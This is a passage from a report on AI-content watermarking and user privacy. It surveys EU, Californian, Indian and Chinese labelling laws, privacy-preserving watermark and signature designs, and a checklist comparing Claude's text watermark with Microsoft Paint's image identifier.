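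The European Commission published a Code of Practice in June to show companies how to comply. The code is voluntary but will probably become an important reference point for demonstrating compliance, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026). Signatories combine several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

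Logging is the part of the EU's approach most likely to affect users' privacy. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which describes an earlier draft of the code, reports that providers could use fingerprints or logs where neither metadata nor watermarks are reliable, as with text, to check later whether content came from a particular AI system. A provider needs only its outputs, or fingerprints of them, for that check, so storing an account name with each one would go beyond the purpose.

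The AI Act also requires organisations that publish AI-generated material to label deepfakes and text that informs the public about matters such as health, elections or law enforcement. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, text needs no label if a person with real judgment has reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The firm advises companies to document the review. For a human rights group, that record could reveal which member of staff worked on a sensitive report, while a label saying that AI wrote the text wouldn't identify anyone. The labelling duty doesn't cover personal, non-professional use of AI, so a private individual can publish an anonymous leaflet without a label.

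Lawyers have only recently begun to treat marking rules as a possible danger to users. In *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights*, Phillips (2026) writes that her firm had been helping companies apply the EU's rules and had assumed such rules were inherently positive. The WITNESS report on Content Credentials made her question this.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to label generative AI output, but the label need not identify the user. In the Huanqiu commentary *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识*, a Chinese expert groups the Act with the EU and Californian laws and argues that they differ in technique but all aim to keep information trustworthy.

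### When a mark counts as personal data

The AI Act leaves most privacy questions to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to personal data. Personal data is any information that relates to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Courts consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, so a number can be personal data even if it contains no name.

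Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show when data that doesn't name anyone can still be personal data. In *Breyer* (2016), a German politician objected to government websites storing visitors' IP addresses. The website operator couldn't identify a visitor from an address alone, but internet providers could. The court held that the addresses were personal data for the operator if it had a legal way to obtain the missing information. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU agency had sent Deloitte comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, with codes instead of names. The court held that such comments can be personal data for the agency, which could match the codes to names, but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone.

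By this test, a watermark made with one shared key adds no personal data, because it is the same for every user. But a detector's result can still be personal data. If a university tests a named student's essay, the finding that it contains Claude's watermark is information about that student.

A request identifier is personal data for the provider as long as a table or log links it to an account. It usually isn't personal data for a stranger who reads it in a picture's metadata, unless the stranger has a realistic way to obtain that record, such as a lawsuit. It stops being personal data for the provider once the provider has erased every copy of the record and any other data that could restore the link. For example, if the file also contains the exact second of the request, a server log with times and account names could identify the account.

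An account number in a watermark is personal data for the provider, and using a separate key for each account has the same effect. The number is probably also personal data for outsiders who can read it, because it links all of one user's texts and the GDPR treats singling a person out as a way of identifying them.

The GDPR doesn't ban marks that identify users, but secret ones would be very hard to defend. The provider would need a legal basis, and the AI Act's duty to mark couldn't supply one because a provider can meet that duty with one key shared by all users. If the provider relied on a legitimate interest in tracing abuse, it would have to show that the marks are necessary and that users' rights don't outweigh that interest. It would also have to tell users about the marks and their purpose.

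EU countries may restrict some of these rights by law, for instance to investigate crime or protect national security. The GDPR therefore protects users less from a mark a government orders than from one a company chooses.

### Keeping and erasing linking records in the EU

Neither Article 50 of the EU AI Act nor the GDPR requires a provider to keep records that link outputs to accounts. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, companies need not keep identifying data merely to comply with the regulation. A provider can therefore delete those records without breaking either law.

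If a user asks for erasure, the provider generally has to delete the link unless an exception applies, such as another legal duty or a pending legal claim. Krishna and colleagues' argument for temporarily overriding such requests is weaker now that a provider can meet its duty with a watermark, without storing chats for detection.

Erasure could also destroy evidence that an innocent user needs. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, if the provider no longer needs the data but the user needs it for a legal claim, the user can have the provider store it without using it for anything else. This protects the user only if they learn of the accusation before the provider deletes the chat.

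A national law that made AI companies keep linking records for every user would be hard to defend before the EU's Court of Justice. In 2014 the court struck down an EU directive that had made phone and internet companies store data about everyone's communications for at least six months. But in 2024 it accepted a French system for identifying suspected copyright infringers from stored IP addresses, provided that internet companies kept the addresses strictly apart from data that would reveal more about people's private lives. A table with only request identifiers and account numbers might meet that condition if the company stored it separately from the chats. Both cases concerned phone and internet companies, so the court could treat chatbots differently.

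### California's unique identifier

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and the state rewrote much of it eight weeks later. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the new version took effect immediately on 30 September and removed an exemption for AI systems with up to a million monthly users. The act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it isn't the reason for Claude's text watermark.

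The new law, SB 1000, requires a hidden disclosure in each file where this is technically feasible (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). The disclosure must give the provider's name, the name and version of the AI system, the time and date, whether the system created or altered the content, and "a unique identifier". It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

The law doesn't specify what the identifier has to identify. A new random number for each picture, like the one in Microsoft Paint, appears to be enough, and so does an account number followed by a picture number. The C2PA standard already gives each set of Content Credentials its own number. Providers must embed a number that could help to trace a picture, but the number can be random, and they don't have to keep a record of who requested the picture.

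The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) defined "personal provenance data" as origin data containing either personal information or unique device, system or service information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. The act required each provider to offer a free detection tool, but prohibited the tool from showing such data and the provider from retaining it from files that people submitted. A 2025 amendment excluded information inside a digital signature from the definition.

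SB 1000 deleted the category and renamed the tool a disclosure verification tool. The tool may not show "personal information" unless the person has expressly agreed after a warning that copies in circulation can't be recalled. The change is smaller than it seems, because California's privacy law defines personal information to include data that someone could reasonably link, even indirectly, to a consumer. An account number should qualify, and so should a request identifier if the provider has kept the table. But the privacy law defines a consumer as a California resident. Read literally, the new wording may no longer protect a user in Texas whose account number is in a picture, whereas the old wording referred to any "particular user".

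Both versions also have a larger gap, because they restrict what the public tool may show but don't forbid a provider to put an account number into a picture and read it with a private decoder. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for legislators, that metadata can contain personal information about a file's creator.

People who check files get stronger protection. The provider may not collect, keep, use or share personal information from the tool's users, or from the files they submit, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the act. So if a journalist checks a leaked picture, the provider can't lawfully build a record of the newsroom's interest in it. TechNet, an industry group, objected that an earlier draft restricted limited operational data companies need to maintain and improve their tools. Some of that data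 may be useful, but a provider can count errors without recording who submitted which picture.

SB 1000 also forbids providers from requiring personal information for access to their AI systems, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the act. Taken literally, this could prohibit compulsory registration, such as the sign-in Microsoft requires for Paint's image features. A court might read the rule more narrowly, since companies also need accounts for payment and security.

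Even a mark with no identifier can reveal something sensitive about a user. Disability Rights California warned the committee that people with conditions such as ALS use AI voices instead of their own, and that labelling those voices could disclose their disability. The legislature responded by exempting systems designed primarily as assistive technology, but only until 2029. From then on, the hidden disclosure must state whether the system is assistive technology. For a recording made with such a system, that would strongly suggest that the speaker is disabled, and anyone with the free tool might be able to read the disclosure.

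From January 2027, large online platforms must also let users inspect data about a file's origin and may not knowingly strip that data or digital signatures from the file. The act defines a digital signature as a method that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the information. A platform may therefore have to preserve a signature that names a photographer, even if the photographer attached it by mistake.

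Websites that offer AI models for download must also stop knowingly offering models that don't add the required disclosures. That will make it harder to find an unmarked image generator, although developers may not learn which identifier a model put into which picture when it runs on a user's own computer. New cameras sold in California from 2028 must by default record their manufacturer, model and the time. They don't have to record a unique identifier, although many printers already add one to each page.

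*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (California State Senate, 2026) quotes the chairs of the working group that drafted the EU code's marking rules as saying that those rules were aligned with California's act. Unlike that act, however, Article 50(2) does not require a unique identifier. A company that uses one kind of image mark worldwide will also put the identifier California requires in its European users' images.

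No general US federal law requires providers to mark AI-generated text, and none specifically forbids a mark that identifies the user. Federal law does forbid companies to deceive consumers, so the Federal Trade Commission could sue a provider that promised its watermark couldn't identify anyone and then marked each account differently. A company that had made no such promise would face less legal risk.

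### India's identifier for a computer

Remfry & Sagar's *INDIA* (2026) reports that India amended its rules for online services in February 2026, effective on the 20th. The changes apply to artificial images, video and audio that look or sound real. Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* notes that the government excluded text and good-faith editing after objections to its draft definition. The government also dropped a plan for visible labels covering at least a tenth of each picture, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*.

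India's amended IT Rules require services to embed permanent metadata or a similar mark in AI-generated content where feasible, with a unique identifier. Summaries of the rules differ on what the identifier identifies. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* describes it as identifying the computer resource used to generate or modify the content. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* refers more specifically to the service's own computer resource.

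The difference matters when a picture is generated on the user's own machine, as with Paint on a Copilot+ PC. An identifier for that machine could lead to its owner, much as printer dots can lead to an office, while one for the company's system would lead only to the company. Hogan Lovells' reading is safer for users and fits a rule that places the duty on services.

India's rules require services to warn users that violations can lead to the disclosure of their identity to victims and to reports to the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Regulation of AI-Generated/Deepfake Content and Synthetically Generated Information (SGI) in India*. Disclosure could help victims of sexual deepfakes, but unlike the US tests for unmasking a speaker, a warning doesn't settle how strong a victim's evidence must be.

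Under older parts of the same rules, services that collect registration details must keep them for 180 days after a user closes the account. They must also answer a lawful government order for information, including one to verify identity, within 72 hours. Neither duty requires a service to record which account generated which picture. But if a service does record this, the registration details could link the picture's identifier to a name for months after the user closes the account.

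If a court or authorised official orders it, large messaging services in India must also identify the first person in the country who sent a message. WhatsApp has challenged that rule in court. An identifier in a picture could let investigators trace the picture past its first sender to the account that generated it.

### Content numbers and real names in China

China comes closest to requiring both marking and identification. Its labelling measures, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, pictures, sound and video. Article 5 requires metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a content reference number. It encourages watermarks but doesn't require them. Copying text out of a file therefore removes the mandatory mark.

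On their face, the marks identify companies. Trivium China's *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025) says they are meant to trace content to the platform that generated it. The content number works like a request identifier. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* notes that there is no globally recognised system of such numbers.

Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content* lists fields that can put two identification numbers in a picture's file. ContentProducer and ProduceID are for the service that made the picture, and ContentPropagator and PropagateID are for the platform that distributed it. If both companies kept the right records, the ProduceID in a picture found on a social network could lead an investigator to the account that generated it, and the PropagateID could lead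 to the account that posted it. If a stranger copied and posted someone else's harmless picture, the PropagateID could help clear the person who made it.

Other Chinese rules can link those accounts to named people. Regulations on synthetic media that took effect in 2023 require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card, and to keep logs as the law prescribes. Phone companies in China must register each phone number to a named person. These legally required records can link a content number to a user's name, even though the number itself doesn't contain it.

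Article 9 of China's 2025 measures requires providers to keep logs for at least six months only for output they supply without a visible label at the user's request. Some sources describe this requirement too broadly. Tech Jacks Solutions lists six months of logs for all labelled content, and OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) refers to logs of all content. The 2023 regulations require logs more generally but do not specify how long to keep them. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, but these need not show which account generated which picture.

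Pictures without a visible label may be the easiest to trace to a user. Under Article 9, a user who wants such a picture must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record. The hidden metadata also stays in the file. OCPL found that Dreamina, a ByteDance image service, offers pictures without visible watermarks to paying customers, who also leave payment details.

Article 10 bans the malicious removal of labels and the supply of tools for it. The word "malicious" could exempt a person who strips metadata to protect a source, but an official hostile to the person's message may still judge the removal malicious. Article 12 also requires providers to share label information to help combat crime. The measures don't require a court to approve each request for a user's identity, a safeguard that the UN's expert on free expression considered essential.

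Chinese officials defend the system as a response to deception. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, a senior regulator calls the use of AI to fabricate and spread false information a common global challenge. OCPL reports that the internet regulator mostly pursues companies, while the police ministry warns, summons and penalises individuals who use AI to produce what it considers fake news. Records that link a picture to a person would therefore be useful to police, though OCPL doesn't report any case of police using a content number this way.

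Tracing often fails at the first step because files lose their metadata so easily. OCPL still found many unlabelled AI videos on major platforms nine months after the measures took effect. The regulator reported clearing 960,000 problematic items in one two-month campaign, but people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day. People who know about the metadata can usually remove it, so tracing is most likely to identify users who don't know it is there.

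## Building and proving a watermark that does not identify users

The safest design for users is a zero-bit watermark with one key for each model, because everyone then gets the same pattern.

A shared key also stops outsiders from telling users apart. Aremu and colleagues tested an observer who had no keys or detector, only texts labeled by account. When each of 16 simulated accounts had its own key, the observer trained a small language model on 4,000 texts per account and then picked the right account for 73 percent of new texts, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. When all 16 shared a key, the observer barely beat guessing. Few people publish thousands of chatbot answers under their own name, and with 100 texts per account the observer was right only 11 percent of the time. The test also used an older watermark that makes some words more common. The researchers suspect that watermarks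 like Claude's, which keep word frequencies the same on average, would make accounts harder to tell apart, but they haven't tested this.

A provider that uses the same key for every user can't trace a long scam after it has deleted the chats. Someone who stole the key could forge the watermark on anyone's text, but the theft wouldn't expose any users.

The design fails when a key has few users. If a provider builds a private version of its model for one hospital and gives it a separate key, every match points to that hospital. The provider can avoid this by using the same key for the hospital's version and the public one. Separate keys for regions, subscription plans or weeks also sort people into groups. With 1,000 keys spread evenly over 100 million accounts, each match narrows the search to 100,000 accounts.

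### If the mark must carry a number

Some laws require an identifier in pictures, and a service may need one to recover lost Content Credentials. The safest identifier is a new random number for each generation. If the provider needs to link that number to an account, it can store the link in a separate table and delete each row after a short, fixed time.

Deleting the rows limits how far back anyone can trace, including victims. If the provider keeps rows for 30 days, a victim who finds a deepfake on day 31 can't use the watermark to trace who made it. Even after the row is deleted, anyone who can read the watermark can use the number to tell that two posts were cut from the same answer.

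Such a table is so cheap to store that cost won't force a provider to delete it, so the provider needs a written deletion rule and a way to enforce it on backups. It could encrypt each day's rows with a new key and destroy that key after 30 days, which makes every copy of those rows unreadable at once. This would still fail if a court ordered the provider to preserve records, or if a server log repeated the identifier next to an account name.

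Some researchers suggest protecting an account number in the watermark rather than leaving it out. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; not the InvisMark team) advises providers to anonymise, encrypt or otherwise protect the embedded message. *CORE-BREW* (2026), a paper on reading multi-bit marks more reliably, recommends a minimal payload, identifiers that change or expire, and restricted access to the detector.

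Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the account number, but a simple cipher turns the same number into the same scrambled number every time, so anyone who can extract the payload can still group a user's texts. The provider can prevent this by adding random bits before it encrypts. For example, a 31-bit account number and 33 random bits make a 64-bit message that encrypts differently each time.

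Such a message is hard to fit into text. With a fairly strong mark, Xu, Hu and colleagues correctly read 97.8 percent of the bits in 64-bit messages from 500 tokens. If errors were independent, the whole message would be correct only about a quarter of the time, and one wrong bit turns a decrypted account number into nonsense. An error-correcting code would help but would need even more text.

Encryption also doesn't stop the provider from identifying users. *QuantileMark* argues that its embedded ID protects privacy because third parties can't interpret it, but concedes that the provider can extract it and link it to a real user. The paper relies on "strong privacy policies" to prevent profiling. A provider could use public-key encryption so that its marking servers can encrypt the account number but only an outside body can decrypt it. With standard elliptic-curve methods, the encrypted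 number would take nearly 290 bits, twice what Paint puts in a picture. The server would also know the account number before encrypting it and could keep a copy. A mark without a payload contains no account number for a thief, a court or a future manager to decrypt.

Changing identifiers regularly has a similar limit. If each account gets a new number every month, outsiders can link an account's texts only within the same month. Aremu and colleagues point out that rotating keys limits linking only if the observer can't get the record connecting old keys to new ones. The provider normally has that record.

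### Who holds the keys and the records

The part of the server that chooses each word needs only the model's probabilities, the preceding words and the shared key. A provider can run it as a separate component that never receives an account number. Adding a per-user mark would then require a change that other engineers are likely to notice. This separation takes little work, but it doesn't stop a manager from approving the change, or an engineer from selecting a different key before the request reaches the component.

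If the provider does use identifiers, different staff should control the watermark key and the account records, so that no employee can trace a user alone. The provider should also run any trace itself and give investigators only the result, because an authority that kept the keys after one investigation could trace other texts.

Putting the two parts in separate organisations gives stronger protection. *CredID* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for identifying which company's model wrote a text. A trusted third party holds a secret identifier for each AI company and turns it into a seed, which the company uses to mark its output. The third party never sees the user's prompt. To trace a text to its source, the third party sends the text and a table of seeds to the companies, which report how well each seed fits.

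This system identifies companies, not users, and extending it to users would expose two weaknesses. The AI company could record which seed it used for each account and later trace users on its own. Each check also shows the found text to several companies, which is a problem if the text is sensitive, such as a whistleblower's memo.

Secret sharing can divide the power to trace more evenly. Suppose a provider encrypts the table that links identifiers to accounts, and the decryption key is the number $s$. A dealer picks a random number $a$ and uses the line

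$$f(x) = s + ax.$$

The provider gets $f(1)$, a data protection authority gets $f(2)$ and a civil liberties group gets $f(3)$. With $s = 20$ and $a = 7$, their shares are 27, 34 and 41. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read the key, 20, at $x = 0$. One share is not enough to find the key, because a line can be drawn from a single point to any possible key. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

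If the parties reassemble the key, they can decrypt the whole table. Threshold decryption is safer because each party applies its share to one encrypted row, and the combined results reveal only that row. But the provider could still save an unencrypted copy when it creates the row. A government that can compel two of the three parties could also trace anyone, so the parties should be in different countries. If two parties lose their shares, nobody can trace users, even in the worst cases of abuse.

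A provider can also promise to trace only under a court order and to notify the user first. This gives the user time to object and to save the conversation that may clear them. It also delays the response to a scam that is still running, so an emergency exception with a judge's review afterwards would be reasonable. The promise doesn't protect users if the provider changes its policy or the courts aren't independent. US courts can also forbid a provider from telling a user about a demand for their records. If somebody stole the account, the notice may reach the thief instead of the user.

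### What a detector should return and remember

A detector for the public, or for teachers and journalists, should report only whether a text carries the watermark or how likely that is. Anthropic says its key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. If a system can also read identifiers, the provider should put that function in a separate program with its own access rules.

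The provider shouldn't store submitted texts or results. It can count each customer's queries for billing without keeping their content. Having an independent organisation run the detector for a shared-key mark would protect privacy further. The organisation would hold the key but no chats, so a journalist could check a leaked memo without showing it to the company that may have the source's conversation on file. The main drawback is that the key could leak from a second place.

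Opening a detector to the public also exposes it to oracle attacks, in which someone edits a marked picture or text and resubmits it until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues recommend that companies first add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys. Using one key for the public detector and another for internal use would not identify users, because both keys would be the same for everybody. Giving each customer a different key would make users identifiable again, which this design is meant to avoid.

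Limiting who may query makes such attacks harder, but it stops ordinary users from checking anything and does not restrain those who get access. Aremu and colleagues report that the EU code of practice already sets purpose, retention and access safeguards for detection services. They want similar rules for tracing that cover who may authorise repeated traces, how long anyone may keep the list of keys, and how a user can contest the result.

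### Proving that everyone gets the same mark

A company can follow all this advice and still have trouble convincing people that its watermark does not identify users. The hardest thing to rule out is a secret mark added only to the outputs of a few chosen users, because outside tests can miss it.

The provider could help a little by publishing a specification of what goes into the seed, how many keys exist and when the system leaves text unmarked. This wouldn't reveal the key, though details of the detector may help people remove the mark. But the specification wouldn't expose secret marks in selected people's text, because the provider could run different code for them.

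A public commitment to a single key is harder to evade. The provider publishes

$$c = H(k, r),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $k$ is the watermark key and $r$ is a random string that stops people from guessing $k$. Nobody can feasibly find a different key that produces the same $c$, so the provider can't switch keys later without anyone noticing. With a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it, the provider could then prove that the key inside $c$ gives a particular text a high score. A journalist could request such proofs for long texts from several accounts. If the provider had used a private key for one of them in place of the shared one, that proof would fail.

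The commitment doesn't rule out a second mark on top of the first. In the tournament behind Claude's and Gemini's watermarks, the system draws candidate words at random before it compares their scores. Because $c$ doesn't specify the source of that randomness, a hidden per-user key could influence the draw.

To close this gap, the provider would have to derive every random number from the committed key, the text and a starting number. An auditor with the model could then rerun a request and check that it produces the same words. The user's device should supply the starting number, because a provider that chose it could try several numbers and send the answer that best fits a hidden key.

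Small rounding differences between chips sometimes change a word, so the auditor would have to tolerate a few mismatches. If the auditor accepts ten in a text of 1,000 words, a hidden mark could use only those ten words. By the earlier estimate, such a text has about 145 free choices of wording, and about 73 of them would match an unrelated key by chance. The hidden mark could raise this to 83 at most, which an unrelated key would reach by chance about once in 20 tries. A provider couldn't pick one account out of millions with so little evidence, although it might still learn something by combining many texts from the same pseudonym.

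An independent auditor who inspects the serving code could reveal selective marking, provided the inspection covers every setting and exception. The auditor should look for anything that changes the key or the randomness for particular accounts, and should test accounts that journalists and activists volunteer. The inspection must also cover other companies' platforms, since Anthropic says that Claude's text carries the watermark when customers use it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Audits are expensive, expose trade secrets and cover only the days when they take place. A secret government order might also forbid the provider from showing the auditor the relevant exception.

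Attested hardware could provide evidence of what software a server runs between audits. When the server starts, a chip computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The user's device checks this hash against a public list and sends the prompt only if the hash is on the list. If the source code is also public, anyone can check whether it treats some accounts differently. If a provider ran separate code for ten dissidents, that code's hash would not be on the list, so their devices would not send their prompts.

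But the hash may cover only the program and not the data it loads later. A program with the correct hash could still load a different watermark key for each account, so the published code has to reject any key that doesn't match the public commitment. The hardware can also fail. In October 2025, researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract the signing secrets from Intel and AMD server chips. They needed physical access to the machine, which a provider already has for its own servers.

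Reports of tracing requests would show users how often police, litigants and governments ask for names, and how often the provider refuses. They cost little and may discourage casual requests, but they would be unlikely to reveal a short secret list of targets. US companies may report secret national security demands only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, so ten targets would be reported in the same range as none. The reports also leave out people whom the provider marks on its own initiative.

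It may be more effective to keep the provider from recognising the people it might want to single out. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, partly for this purpose. The user's device sends each request through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address. It proves its right to use the service with a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user. Apple also publishes the server software, and devices use attestation to check that the server is running it. A chatbot provider that adopted this design couldn't easily choose a watermark key based on the user's account, because the server generating the answer wouldn't know the account. However, the provider would lose much of its ability to spot abusers, and people would still reveal themselves if they typed their names into a prompt.

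### Signing files without naming the signer

Content Credentials need different tools, because a signature is supposed to show who vouches for a file. Under the current C2PA standard, the signer uses an X.509 certificate, in which an issuer such as a certificate authority confirms who or what holds a signing key. Paquin explains that an issuer can always recognise a certificate it gave to a particular person or device. His 2026 post compares four ways to reduce this exposure:

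| Tool | Can viewers link two files by the same signer? | Can the issuer recognise the signer? | Does it fit the current C2PA standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous certificate | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| One-use certificate | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signature | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof about a certificate | No | No | Partly |

With a pseudonymous certificate, the signer vouches for their own key. This suits an artist like Banksy who wants the public to recognise genuine works without learning the artist's name. Such a certificate can't prove that a photographer belongs to a news agency, because nobody else has confirmed the signer's claims.

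One-use certificates, which Google uses on its Pixel 10 phone, give each picture a different signing key. Like random request identifiers, these certificates prevent strangers from linking two pictures to each other but still let the issuer trace both.

BBS signatures also prevent the issuer from linking a credential to its uses. For example, a news agency signs a credential that lists several facts about a photographer, such as name, employer and country. For each picture, the photographer's software produces a new proof that reveals only the chosen fact, for instance the employer. Neither viewers nor the agency can connect the proof to the original credential or to the photographer's other pictures.

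With the fourth tool, the photographer signs the picture using an ordinary certificate, then replaces the signature with a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can check that nobody has altered the picture, that the certificate was valid and that a trusted authority issued it, but the certificate's serial number and public key stay hidden. A whistleblower could use this to show that a recording carries a genuine company credential without the company learning whose it is. Paquin has built prototypes of this tool and of the BBS version. Existing equipment can make the original signature, but today's checking software can't read the anonymised result.

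Both methods hide a person only among the others who could have signed, which is little protection in a small agency. The scene or camera angle may narrow the search further. Anonymity also makes it harder to hold a member accountable for signing a fake, because the agency can't tell whose credential to cancel.

A chatbot provider can avoid most of this by signing generated files itself, with the same certificate for all users. The signature shows which company's system made the file. Giving each customer a separate certificate would work like a per-user key that anyone can read.

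Young, Paquin and colleagues call privacy a critical component of laws on the origin of content. They see value in identity when a person or organisation deliberately includes it. By that standard, software should leave names out unless the user adds them. Their report is less helpful on hidden identifiers. They favour signed credentials with a watermark ID that can retrieve them, which is what InvisMark was designed for. They call for more research on whether one central collection or many separate stores should hold the credentials. A central collection would be riskier for users because whoever ran it could see which pictures people look up.

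### Ten questions for any watermark

This checklist applies these safeguards to Claude's text watermark and to the identifier in Microsoft Paint's pictures. "Shown" means that people outside the company have evidence for the answer, even if the answer is bad for users. "Asserted" means that the answer rests on the company's word, and "unknown" means that public information doesn't settle it.

| Question | Claude's text watermark | Paint's image identifier |
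|---|---|---|
| 1. Does every user get the same mark? | Asserted: yes | Shown: no, every request gets a new number |
| 2. Does the mark carry a number or other message? | Asserted: nothing that identifies a user | Shown: yes, a 16-byte GUID |
| 3. Does anything about the user affect the mark? | Asserted: no, only the key and the preceding words | Unknown: a Microsoft server issues the number, and outsiders can't see how |
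| 4. Do any records link the mark to an account? | Asserted: nobody can trace the mark to a person | Unknown: Microsoft collects user identifiers with prompts but may not store the GUID beside them |
| 5. When does the provider erase such records? | Asserted: there is no link to erase | Unknown |
| 6. Who must approve a trace, and does the user hear of it? | Asserted: no trace is possible | Unknown |
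| 7. Can outsiders read an identifier? | Asserted: the key gives only a likelihood | Shown: yes, in the Content Credentials |
| 8. Does the detector keep submitted content or the names of those who ask? | Unknown | Unknown for the mark in the pixels |
| 9. Is there a full public specification? | Shown: no, Anthropic has named the method but not published all its settings | Shown: no, a developer had to reverse-engineer it |
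| 10. Has an independent auditor ruled out special treatment of selected accounts? | Unknown | Unknown: Li could inspect the program but not the server |

Most of Claude's answers are reassuring but rely on Anthropic's own statements. They all depend on the first three, because if every user gets the same mark, there is no user-specific mark to link, erase or disclose. Anthropic could easily strengthen those three answers by using the more detailed technical guidance it has promised to publish how many keys it uses, what selects among them and whether any account has an exception. Only an audit or attested servers could change the tenth answer to "shown".

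The Paint column contains more established facts because Li could reverse-engineer the program. Tom's Hardware reports a view that the feature may be a response to Article 50, which calls for a machine-readable mark "but not a prompt-specific GUID". CyberInsider mentions recent cases in which other identifiers held by Microsoft helped investigators link online activity to a particular Windows device, so the unanswered questions about Microsoft's records matter in practice.

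Office Watch advises people to treat every AI picture from Paint as if it were signed with their name in invisible ink. That goes further than the evidence, but it is a sensible precaution for someone in danger. Microsoft could answer questions 4 to 6 without changing the watermark. If it needs the GUID only to recover lost credentials, it could keep a table with no account names and let an auditor confirm that its moderation logs don't contain the GUID.
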